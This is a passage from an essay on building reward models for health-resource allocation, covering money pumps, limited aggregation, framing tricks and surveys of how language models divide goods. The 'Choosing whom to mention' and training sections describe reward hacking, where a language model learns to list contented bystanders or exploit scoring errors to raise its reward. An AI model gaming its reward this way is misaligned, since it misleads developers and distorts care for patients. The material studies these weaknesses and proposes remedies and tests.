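Armstrong and Mindermann explain why preferring simpler explanations doesn't help. Each of the three accounts needs little more than a description of the behaviour, whereas a realistic account also has to describe human values and biases. For any realistic account, there is also another of almost the same length that reverses both the values and the planner.

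Error models therefore need assumptions that can't be inferred from behaviour. Evans and colleagues assumed that people who give in to temptation act against their preferences. Correcting for similarity requires assuming that overlooking a difference in severity is a mistake, and that people's written explanations are honest. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They point out that people often agree about when someone else is irrational, so they must share many of these assumptions. Few would object to a model that treats the layout of a screen as irrelevant to whom a hospital should treat, but many egalitarians would reject the assumption that Carl's welfare is irrelevant.

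## How optimisation exploits each kind of reward model

A reward model can match people's judgements in ordinary cases and still give bad results once its verdicts matter to someone. People who want a certain verdict will look for a way to present the case that produces it. Training also pushes a language model towards the highest-scoring answers, including those that score highly by mistake.

### Money pumps

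The money pump is the standard argument against cyclic preferences. Suppose a hospital manager follows a pairwise preference function that has learned the cycle from the similarity experiment, so it favours treating A over B, B over C, and C over A. The hospital has hired a contractor to carry out A, and each change of plan costs $100. The contractor offers to switch from A to C, then from C to B, then from B back to A. The function favours each switch, so the manager pays for all three, and the hospital has spent $300 to end up with A again.

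Gustafsson (2022) explains in *Money-Pump Arguments* that this version fails against anyone who thinks ahead. A manager who knows that all three offers are coming can see that switching to B would lead to paying to get A back. The model favours C over that outcome, so the manager stops at C, having paid once.

Gustafsson describes another pump that works even against foresight. The contractor makes up to three offers, each only if the manager has refused the one before:

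1. Pay $100 to keep A and end the negotiation.
2. Switch from A to B for free.
3. Switch from A to C for free.

At the third offer, the manager would switch from A to C, because the model favours C over A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the manager would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between paying $100 to keep A and ending up with B. The model favours A even with $100 less, so the manager pays. The manager could have kept A without paying by refusing all three offers.

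Reasoning backwards like this usually assumes that people would keep choosing rationally, and trust themselves to do so, even after an irrational choice. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) point out that this assumption isn't needed when the recommended choice ends the series, as paying does here.

The argument that cycles are irrational still needs several other assumptions:

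- Whenever someone favours one option over another, there is some fee small enough not to change that.
- A choice should depend only on the options that are still open.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free.
- Preferences that force you to do this in any possible situation are irrational, however unlikely the situation is.

The last assumption matters less to a developer, who wants to know how much the hospital is likely to lose. Contractors who make the right offers in the right order may be rare, but a cycle can waste money without them. Software that revises a plan whenever the model favours the revision could go from A to C to B and back to A for as long as it runs.

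A developer can also make the second assumption false by giving the system a memory and a rule, from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, that it never accepts an option worse than one it has already turned down. The manager would then refuse B, because the model favours A, and refuse C, because C is worse than B, so there would be no reason to pay to keep A. But the rule creates a new weakness, because someone who wants A to go ahead can offer B first to block C.

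Models whose scores depend on the available options have a similar weakness. The health manager who follows Aggregate Relevant Claims switches from preventing 200 mild harms to preventing ten severe ones if saving a dying person is also an option. Anyone who favours the ten can therefore get that result by adding a dying patient to the list, even though that patient will get no help. *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* (Privitera, 2017) argues that Voorhoeve has not solved the problems caused by requiring cyclical choices. A developer who keeps the principle should at least check that the hospital could carry out every option on the list.

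### Choosing whom to mention

These pumps cannot work on a scalar reward that always scores the whole outcome. Each paid swap has to raise the score, but A with $300 less scores lower than A, so no series of such swaps can lead from A to A with $300 less.

This holds even if the reward contains bystander reversals. On the egalitarian score used earlier, plan X beats plan Y when Ana and Ben are the clinic's only patients, but Y beats X when Carl is also a patient. If Carl really arrived and then left, a short-sighted manager might pay to switch to Y and pay again to switch back. A manager who knew that Carl would leave would score the final outcome, which doesn't include him, and stay with X.

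The protection disappears if the model has information only about the people a prompt mentions. A contractor could then mention Carl, collect a fee for switching to Y, leave him out of the next prompt and collect another fee for switching back to X. Carl is in the clinic throughout, and every statement in both prompts is true. Someone who only wants plan X can get it by leaving Carl out once.

This trick doesn't work on an additive reward if both options list the same people, but it can work if the lists differ, as they might when a language model writes the descriptions that the reward model scores. A utilitarian total gives X 11 points and Y 12, but an answer that recommends X and also mentions Carl, who is at 10, gets 21. Training would therefore teach the language model to mention as many contented bystanders as possible. The egalitarian score has the same problem, since X with Carl gets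 5.89 and Y without him gets 5.00.

The developer of an additive reward can fix this by scoring only how much better or worse off each person is than if the clinic did nothing. Carl then adds zero to the score whether or not the answer mentions him. The description must still include everyone the plan helps or harms, but an auditor can ignore everyone else.

This fix doesn't work for an egalitarian reward, because Carl's level affects how much Ana's and Ben's changes count. The developer could instead take the list of people from the clinic's records, so that the person asking can't edit it. Someone still has to decide whether the list should cover the ward, the hospital or the whole city. That choice can change which plan the reward ranks higher, as the earlier example with a thousand bystanders showed, so it should come before anyone knows which plan it would favour.

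### Splitting and merging decisions

A decision's boundaries in time can matter as much as its list of people. Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, uses this to argue that no version of limited aggregation is adequate. Wu retells the argument with three cases, which are easier to follow with definite numbers:

- You can cure a stranger's headache, with a one-in-a-billion chance that someone else will die. It seems you should, since people take similar risks when they drive to buy someone an aspirin.
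- You can cure a billion headaches, but one person out of a billion others will certainly die. Believers in limited aggregation say you must not.
- You walk down a corridor past a billion buttons. Each cures one headache and gives someone else one of the billion tickets in a lottery whose winner will die.

Pressing any single button seems just like the first case, so you should press it. But pressing them all has the same result as the second case.

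Wu shows that the problem doesn't depend on risk. Suppose 20 arms outweigh a life and 20 fingers outweigh an arm, but no number of fingers outweighs a life. A rescuer knows they will face three separate choices, each between two islands.

| | First option | Second option | Verdict of limited aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 lives | 40 arms | Second |
| Tuesday | 80 arms | 1,600 fingers | Second |
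| Wednesday | 3,200 fingers | 1 life | Second |
| All three as one choice | 2 lives, 80 arms, 3,200 fingers | 1 life, 40 arms, 1,600 fingers | First |

A rescuer who makes each day's choice separately saves exactly half as many lives, arms and fingers as they could have. Whoever decides whether to present the days as one choice or three therefore controls the result.

A scalar reward has the same problem if it scores each day's outcome separately, because the three days involve different people and the scores never have to form a single order. It avoids the problem if it scores the whole week and always gives a higher score when more people are saved from each kind of harm.

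Wu thinks a defender of limited aggregation has to choose between judging each decision by itself and judging whole plans. Wu's argument for judging each decision by itself is that Monday's choice makes no difference to the people on Wednesday's islands, so they give the rescuer no reason to act on Monday. Horton objects that the rescuer would then have to take the first option in all three choices if a single button on Monday could do this, but would otherwise have to take the second option in each. It seems absurd to require a series of choices while forbidding someone to skip straight to its result.

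Judging whole plans has a different odd result. If the rescuer has a weak heart and may die on Monday night, the right choice on Monday depends on whether the rescuer will be alive on Wednesday. Wu replies that each of Horton's objections relies on the idea behind the other way of judging, so someone committed to one way can resist the objection to it.

When the eight possible plans are compared two at a time, each is worse than some other plan. Any plan that includes a first option can be improved by replacing that option with the same day's second option and leaving everything else unchanged. The only plan that can't be improved this way takes the second option every day, and it is worse than the plan that takes the first option every day. These comparisons therefore don't establish Wu's view that the judgement of whole plans favours the first option every day, and a developer would need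 a further rule for choosing among the plans.

The rescuer could also be resolute, that is, adopt a plan and stick to it. But on Wednesday this requires saving 3,200 fingers and letting someone die, which limited aggregation is supposed to rule out. Gustafsson's general objection to resoluteness is that the reasons for adopting a plan may no longer apply when the time comes to act. Software can be more resolute than a person because a developer can lock in the plan on Monday. Even so, the person on Wednesday's island would still have a good complaint.

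Describing the options more finely might remove the inconsistency. Saving fingers after saving two lives could count as a different act from just saving fingers. Gustafsson replies that any series of choices would count as consistent without some limit on such distinctions, so he would allow only those that a rational person may care about. Voorhoeve's appeal to disrespect arguably passes this test, because it concerns how the manager treats someone who could have lived. It is harder to see why rescues on Monday should weaken a stranger's claim on Wednesday.

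How someone pairs the options can matter too. An example in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* has four groups: one person will die, five will each lose a limb, a hundred will become paraplegic and a thousand will each lose a finger.

- If the choices are death against limbs and paraplegia against fingers, the hospital saves the limbs and the fingers.
- If they are death against fingers and paraplegia against limbs, it saves the dying person and the hundred.

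Either result is possible under both pairings, so an administrator who controls the pairing controls who gets help. Merging wards can also change the verdict. If treating the limbs also means treating the fingers, and treating the dying person also means treating the hundred, the paper argues for treating the dying person and the hundred.

The paper proposes treating two choices as one only when a decision in the first restricts the options in the second. This answers an example of Horton's in which the verdict seems to depend on whether your arms are long enough to press two buttons at once. The rule is useful because a developer can check for restrictions, and superficial changes to a form wouldn't count. But an administrator could still actually merge the wards, and the rule treats the three days on the islands separately, so the rescuer still saves half as many people.

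With an additive reward, splitting or merging independent decisions makes no difference, because the best total is the sum of the best result for each decision. But to match Monday's and Tuesday's verdicts, an additive reward would have to give an arm more than a twentieth of the value of a life, and a finger more than a twentieth of the value of an arm. The 3,200 fingers would then be worth more than eight lives, so a system maximising this reward would let the person die on Wednesday.

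### Enough small benefits

Under an additive reward, enough small benefits outweigh saving a life. An optimiser that searches many possible programmes is likely to find one where this happens. Oregon's commission found one in 1990 just by ranking treatments. Voorhoeve points out that if the state had funded treatments from the top of that list until the money ran out, it could have paid for capping teeth but not for treating acute appendicitis.

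Suppose an operation for appendicitis costs $6,000 and gives the patient 40 quality-adjusted years, and a tooth cap costs $50 and gives half a year, spread over a lifetime. The operation costs $150 per year gained and the cap costs $100. If the budget is $6 million and 120,000 people need caps, funding the treatment with the lowest cost per year means spending all the money on caps. That gains 60,000 years, while spending it on operations would have saved a thousand appendicitis patients and gained 40,000.

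One explanation for the public outcry is that the ranking used the wrong weights. This is supported by surveys in which the median respondent gives some extra weight to severe illness. With the Norwegian committee's triple weight, the operation costs $50 per weighted year and ranks first unless a cap costs less than $25. For any finite weight, there is some price below which the cap ranks first.

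Voorhoeve supports the rival diagnosis, that many people object to any such adding up, with a 1998 survey of 83 Spanish students by Pinto-Prades and Lopez-Nicolas. Most would save ten newborn babies rather than relieve moderate pain in a very large number of people, such as 100,000, but most would also relieve a large enough burden for many people rather than save the ten. The survey is weak evidence because it suggested an upper limit on the numbers and didn't specify how healthy the babies would be. A developer could compare the diagnoses by asking people about the ranking that better weights would produce. If they still object whenever treating teeth comes first, whatever the price, changing the weights won't satisfy them.

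If the second diagnosis is right, the developer could use the fixed threshold described earlier, which adds up severe harms and uses minor ones only to break ties. But almost any two health programmes differ slightly in the risk of death. If reducing that risk counts as a benefit above the threshold, minor harms will almost never matter. A supplier could then take the clinic's whole budget for minor ailments in return for a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing a death. Gustafsson makes a similar objection to anyone who would pay a fixed price for an arbitrarily small change in the chances, and calls it almost a money-pump argument. Horton's first case suggests that most people don't judge this way, since they would cure the headache despite the risk. The developer could ignore risks below some level, but a billion such risks could add up to a death, as they do in the corridor.

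### Training on scores from inconsistent answers

These weaknesses grow when a developer trains a language model to get high scores. Dong and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gao and others that measured how a learned reward's scores diverge from the true reward as optimisation gets stronger.

Inconsistent preferences can create more errors for the optimiser to exploit. Suppose 73% of annotators choose A over B, 73% choose B over C and 73% choose C over A, but the developer never collects the comparison between C and A. The fitted scores are then 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. With β, the strength of optimisation, at 5, a model that initially recommended each option equally often would now recommend A 99.3% of the time, although 73% of annotators prefer C to A. The winner depends on which comparison is missing. If it were the one between A and B, the model would recommend B 99.3% of the time,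 although 73% of annotators prefer A to B.

Collecting equal numbers of all three comparisons gives every option the same score. This is fairer, but any small error in the reward can then decide the result. If the reward model gives A an extra half-point because its description is longer, the same training leads to A 86% of the time.

Dong and colleagues found that training the representation (the features the reward model uses) and the reward together does not reliably solve the problem. Neither kind of loss is guaranteed to fall at each round, and the process stops changing only if every response in the data has the same reward. They studied how well rewards fit people's choices but did not test how much harm comes from optimising them.

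An optimiser could also exploit the previous section's variance formula, which can penalise a gain that harms nobody. For four patients at 5, 5, 5 and 25, reducing the best-off patient to 18 helps nobody but raises the score from 6.25 to 6.67. Annotators might never see such a plan, because no sensible clinic would propose it. The developer can prevent this exploit by allowing only formulas that rise whenever someone gains and nobody loses. The egalitarian score based on average gaps has this property.

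| Reward model | Main weakness | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over people | Enough small benefits outweigh any life | Give severe harms more weight, or set a threshold and a rule for tiny risks |
| One score per outcome | The verdict depends on which people and decisions the description includes | Take the list of people from records, and score related decisions together |
| Any scalar reward fitted to cyclical choices | The choice of comparisons, or a small error, decides the winner | Collect every comparison equally often, and check the winner against each rival directly |
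| Pairwise preference function | Someone can charge for swaps that lead back to the start | Choose among all the options at once, and limit later swaps |
| Scores that depend on the options | Adding an option that nobody will choose can change the verdict | Fix the list in advance, and check that each option is possible |

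## Whether language models and reward models show the human pattern

Developers can test a finished system for the reversals people make. They need separate tests for chat models, which write recommendations for users, and reward models, which score existing recommendations. Nearly all published experiments on allocation used chat models. Many of these models switch sides when more people are added to one side of a choice, but no published experiment seems to have tested either kind of model for bystander or two-sided reversals.

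### How chat models divide goods

Han and colleagues took the answers of 150 people who had each judged ten divisions of goods, and asked seven chat models the same questions. In one question, you are one of four pirates sharing ten items that you value at $236 in total. You get a trophy and a jacket, which you value at $73 together. That is more than $59, a quarter of the total, but another pirate may have something you would like better. Some versions ask whether your share is acceptable, and others ask whether you want to swap.

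Agreement with the matched person ranged from 55% for DeepSeek-R1 to 67% for Phi-4, a small model. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest of the seven, reached 61%. Guessing would give 50%, and no model could have reached 100%, because people who saw the same question often disagreed. Comparing each model's most common answer with people's most common answer gives higher figures, from 60% to 82%.

When a swap would benefit both pirates, every model took it more than 80% of the time, while people took it less than half the time. People sometimes gave up value to help another pirate, which most of the models never did. The wording of the question also affected people and models differently. People judged their share fair 73% of the time when asked whether it was acceptable, but only 31% of the time when they had to turn down a swap. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 25% to 46%. A developer who used DeepSeek-R1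 in place of annotators would get a different standard from each question, and the difference would run in the opposite direction from people's.

Han and colleagues also fine-tuned two of the models on the human answers. Phi-4 improved on some questions, mainly by giving the most common human answer, but Gemma-3-27B's accuracy on the swap questions fell by more than 40%. Copying the most common answer, like strong optimisation, can turn a modest shift in people's answers into a complete reversal.

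Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked models to divide goods among other people, which is closer to what a clinic does than judging one's own share, as the pirates did. They used cases from a 2007 study with human participants and ran each case 100 times on four models from 2024. Their simplest illustration has three goods and two people, one of whom values the goods at 45, 20 and 35, and the other at 35, 40 and 25.

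| First person gets | Second person gets | Values | What the division achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good 1 | Goods 2 and 3 | 45 and 65 | The best result for the worse-off person |
| Goods 1 and 3 | Good 2 | 80 and 40 | The highest total |
| Good 3 | Good 1 (good 2 is thrown away) | 35 and 35 | Perfect equality |

The people in the 2007 study often chose the most equal division available. The models rarely proposed one unless it also left nobody envying anyone else. But when Hosseini and Khanna asked for the fairest option on a list, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently picked the equal one. These two models may have favoured equality but been bad at finding equal divisions, which requires searching through many combinations. A reward model scores finished proposals, so its task is more like picking from the list.

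Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 models hand out tasks over many rounds to 12 smaller language models. More tasks counted as more welfare for the recipient. The score was the product of efficiency and equality, where efficiency was the number of successes relative to cost and equality was 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the tasks received.

| Who or what allocated the tasks | Equality | Efficiency | Score |
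|---|---|---|---|
| A rule favouring whoever had received the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| A rule favouring the most efficient recipients | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best model | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5-High, the worst model | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models lean strongly towards efficiency at the expense of equality. Comparison with the simple rules in the table suggests that the models were also bad at the task. Random choice beat 15 of the 20 models. GPT-5 got half the equality of random choice and only 31% more efficiency, when a simple rule could get more than three times as much. The models could see only the last three turns, which must have made it hard to tell who was performing well. These results are only weak evidence of how the models would treat patients.

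The nearest evidence on patients comes from *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), in which models often departed from the human majority when a choice involved a contested trade-off. For example, they often did not trade off a patient's serious crimes against the patient's drinking or number of dependent children, even where people were willing to. These trade-offs were between patients' characteristics, so although the pattern resembles a rule of absolute priority, it doesn't show whether the models would let enough smaller harms outweigh a larger one.

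### How chat models respond to numbers

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report the clearest one-sided switches in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*. They tested six vision-language models on nine dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, varying the ratio of lives saved to lives lost from 1:10 to 10:1. When the dilemmas were presented as text, most models became more willing to act as the ratio rose. Llama-3.2-90B acted about 10% of the time at the lowest ratio and 60% at the highest.

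When the models received the same dilemmas as pictures containing the descriptions, the switch often disappeared. Llama-3.2-90B acted between 30% and 35% of the time whatever the ratio, and LLaVA-v1.6-34B went from rarely acting to almost always acting. Yang and colleagues ruled out illegible text as the explanation by checking that the models could read the descriptions. A developer who tested a model only with text could easily conclude that it takes numbers into account, and then deploy it on scanned forms, where it doesn't.

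Both sides in these dilemmas face death, so the results can't distinguish someone who always adds up harms from someone who accepts limited aggregation. The same limit applies to *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), which measures how often a model saves the larger group when it must choose between one person and two, or one and five. A model could save the larger group every time and still judge that no number of headaches outweighs a death.

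Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of different kinds of outcomes. They showed each pair in both orders and fitted a score to each outcome, much as a reward model does. Among the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, whereas choosing by coin flip would produce cycles in 25%.

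This is good evidence that the large models' choices follow an order, but weak evidence that the models would avoid the cycles people make. The descriptions ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs winning the right to own property, so few sets of three would have contained close alternatives. By contrast, in the experiment where 35% of people made a predicted cycle, the researchers designed the options to look alike in one respect.

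Mazeika and colleagues then varied quantities, such as the number of lives saved in a given country, and found that a logarithmic curve often fitted the scores very well:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

Here N is the quantity, and a and b are fitted separately for each good. On this curve, going from 1 life to 10 adds as much to the score as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The curve for a single good can't show whether the model undervalues large groups, even though its shape resembles Slovic's fading concern for large numbers. Suppose preventing M deaths scores 2 ln(M) + 10 and preventing N paraplegias scores 2 ln(N) + 6. The scores are equal when N is about 7.4 times M, whether M is one or a million. An additive reward would produce the same trades.

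Reversals depend on whether the slopes differ between goods. Suppose deaths keep the same curve, and curing N headaches scores 0.5 ln(N). One death then equals about 485 million headaches, but two deaths equal 16 times as many, or about 7.8 billion. Offered the choice twice, this model would cure 500 million headaches each time rather than prevent one death. If the two choices were combined, it would prevent the two deaths rather than cure a billion headaches. This is a two-sided reversal, and comparing fitted slopes would be an easy way to look for others.

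Because a logarithm has no ceiling, a model that refused at every number of headaches would need a different curve.

Mazeika and colleagues used the curves to calculate exchange rates between lives, and reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. However, the prompt presented each option as an observation about the world and asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer. A model may answer differently when asked whom to save, for example by choosing where to send a rescue team.

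### Whether stated preferences carry over

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated this kind of measurement on seven newer models, using political policies and saved lives that differed by religion, nationality or species. The fitted scores predicted 94% of the choices the researchers had held back. The researchers then told each model that if its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low.

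Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better work, since what they produced when asked directly to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons. So their preferences didn't make them try harder. But writing a better essay to save more lives is an indirect way of acting on a preference, and a model whose essays don't improve with the incentive could still follow its ranking when asked to allocate medicine.

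*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' stated choices about payoffs, inequality and the environment to predict what they would do in the final round of several games. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own payoff. How the mismatch between prediction and behaviour affected a partner's payoff depended on the game and the model.

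A developer who uses a chat model to label comparisons trains directly on its stated choices, so those choices matter even if they affect nothing else the model does. The format of the question matters too. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked ten models how it would feel to win or lose sums between £0.20 and £12. They modelled the ratings as a power of the amount, where an exponent of 1 means ten times the money is rated ten times as intense.

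GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 gave ratings in every format. When they rated each sum in a separate prompt, the exponents were between about 0.16 and 0.20, which makes £10 only about one and a half times as intense as £1. When they rated all the sums in one prompt, the exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, which makes £10 seven to ten times as intense. People showed a similar change with the polar bears, giving more weight to the number of animals once they could compare two numbers. Ratings of lives may not follow the same pattern as ratings of money, but a developer who collects ratings of rescue plans one at a time has reason to check whether they do.

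### Details that change the answer

Sauter and Schirmer (2026) studied several kinds of extra detail besides a bystander in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. They started from 302 dilemmas in which someone can break a moral rule for a good reason. In one, the only way to save a group of hostages is to kill a gang's leader. They then added a sentence about good consequences, described the hostages' screams, or made the hostages the reader's family.

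Most of these additions made the 22 models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule, and some models reversed their judgements. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 were rarely undecided about the original dilemmas but often changed sides after an addition, so guessing is unlikely to explain their reversals.

Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. The additions moved people by 8 to 12 points on average, about as much as they moved the models. But people responded most strongly to the family version, while most of the models responded most strongly to the consequences. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 65% of the original dilemmas, the highest rate among the best-aligned models from each company, though the correlation between its shifts and theirs was only 0.28 to 0.50. Agreement on the original dilemmas is therefore a poor guide to agreement once something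 is added.

The researchers tried to keep the number of people fixed, so they didn't mean to test any of the four reversals. But one of their additions arguably did test one, because the sentence about consequences in the hostage case mentions preventing further crimes by the gang, and a reader could count the future victims as new people on one side. The experiment also had no control with a morally irrelevant addition, which a test of bystanders would need.

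They found a way to reduce the shifts in one small model, Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the difference between its internal activity on the modified dilemmas and on the originals, then subtracted that average from its activity while it answered. This could remove the average shift, but it lowered scores on general benchmarks by 1 to 3 points. A developer might correct a reversal in a similar way after training, but the method would weaken sensible responses to a detail along with mistaken ones.

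Discussion between models can also change their judgements. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had copies of the same model discuss dilemmas in twos and threes for six rounds. All six models judged directly harming one person to benefit others more acceptable after discussion than alone, though GPT-4.1 did so reliably only in threes. Human groups shift in the same direction, and one study traced their shift to greater sensitivity to consequences. The models' shift came from giving less weight to moral rules or from greater impartiality, depending on the model. Since models and people can shift in the same direction for different reasons, a developer shouldn't treat models' judgements after discussion as a stand-in for what people would conclude on reflection.

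### What is known about reward models

Researchers have tested reward models on moral questions, but apparently never on allocation cases. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) includes two sets of questions about everyday right and wrong. One model, Skywork-Gemma-27B, scored only 65% and 66% on these, although it scored 94% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. A high general score therefore doesn't guarantee that a reward model handles moral cases well, and allocation is probably no exception.

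A reward model's values come partly from the language model it is built on, as well as from annotators' answers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built from the language models Llama and Gemma had systematically different values. The difference remained when the researchers trained their own reward models on the same comparisons. Two developers could therefore train on the same answers about deaths and paraplegias and end up with reward models whose preferences switch at different group sizes. The risk is greatest for group sizes that no annotator judged.

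*EVALUESTEER* (2025) found that reward models also score longer and more formal answers higher, and tend to give style more weight than the user's values. Length could easily distort a test with bystanders, because an answer that mentions Carl is longer than one that doesn't and might score higher for that reason alone.

### The missing test

The table shows why existing experiments do not answer most of the question. The experiments that varied the number of people changed only how many people an option would save or sacrifice.

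| Experiment | Newest models tested | Did the number of people vary? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Khanna | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Not within a case |
| Mazeika and colleagues | GPT-4o | Yes, within an option |
| Keshmirian and colleagues | GPT-4.1, Qwen3 | Not within a case |
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 | No, always twelve recipients |
| Yang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-VL | Yes, on one side |
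| Sauter and Schirmer | GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No, by design |
| Zhou and Ackerman | GPT-5.4 mini, Qwen3.6 Plus | Yes, within an option |
| Han and colleagues | GPT-5.6-Terra | No, always four people |

Even GPT-5.6-Terra is a generation behind the leading models of late 2026, and most of the others are older. The trends don't show what a newer model would do. Larger models had fewer cycles in Mazeika and colleagues' data, but the advanced reasoning models in Han and colleagues' experiment agreed with people less than Phi-4 did.

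A direct test would put matched questions to people, a chat model and a reward model. The cases could come from the human experiments and puzzles described earlier:

| Reversal | First questions | Changed question |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided switch | One death or one paraplegia | One death or 10,000 paraplegias |
| Bystander reversal | Plan x or plan y, with Carl at 20 | The same plans, with Carl at 0 |
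| Two-sided reversal | One life or 1,000 fingers, and a second life or ten arms | Both lives, or all the fingers and arms |
| Cycle | 48 mild cases or 27 worse ones, and those 27 or 19 still worse ones | The 48 or the 19 |

A version of the one-sided case with headaches would show whether a switch depends on the size of the smaller harm. The bystander case should also have a version without Carl, to test the effect of adding him as well as the effect of his welfare.

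Each kind of participant needs its own way of repeating the questions:

1. People answer each version several times, under the design described earlier for annotators.
2. The chat model answers each version many times in fresh conversations, with the options in both orders. If its settings make it repeat itself exactly, the researchers reword the question.
3. The reward model reads a prompt that describes the case and scores one answer recommending each option. The same text always gets the same score, so the researchers need perhaps twenty wordings of each pair of answers, matched for length.

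Suppose that, averaged over the twenty wordings, plan y scores 0.8 higher than plan x when Carl is at 20 and 0.3 lower when he is at 0. The reward model has reversed its preference, and the change in Carl's level has moved the gap by 1.1. To show that Carl's welfare is responsible, the researchers also change something irrelevant, such as the colour of the waiting room. If that moves the gap by 0.1, the response to Carl is probably real. If it moves the gap by 1.0, the reward model is reacting to almost any change in the text. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* points out that each reward model has its own arbitrary scale, so the figure of 1.1 can't be compared with another model's figure, but researchers can still compare which models reverse.

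The test for cycles needs a separate prompt for each pair. The score for "Treat the 27" can then depend on which other group the prompt mentions, so a cycle is possible even though every answer gets a single number.

Ideally, the test would use the annotators whose comparisons trained the reward model. If they switch when Carl's level changes and the reward model doesn't, training has removed the reversal, perhaps without anyone deciding that it should. If the reward model switches and none of the annotators do, the cause could be the pooling of their answers or the language model it was built from. Training a second reward model on the same comparisons, but from a different language model, would help to show which. If only one of the two reward models switches, the reversal probably comes from its language model, but if both do, it more likely comes from the comparisons or the way the developer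 combined them.

For the mild health problems, half the questions should state each patient's gain outright, which the original screens did not do. If people then stop choosing in a cycle but a reward model trained on the original layout still does so, the model has learned to reproduce choices people made because they overlooked the gains.
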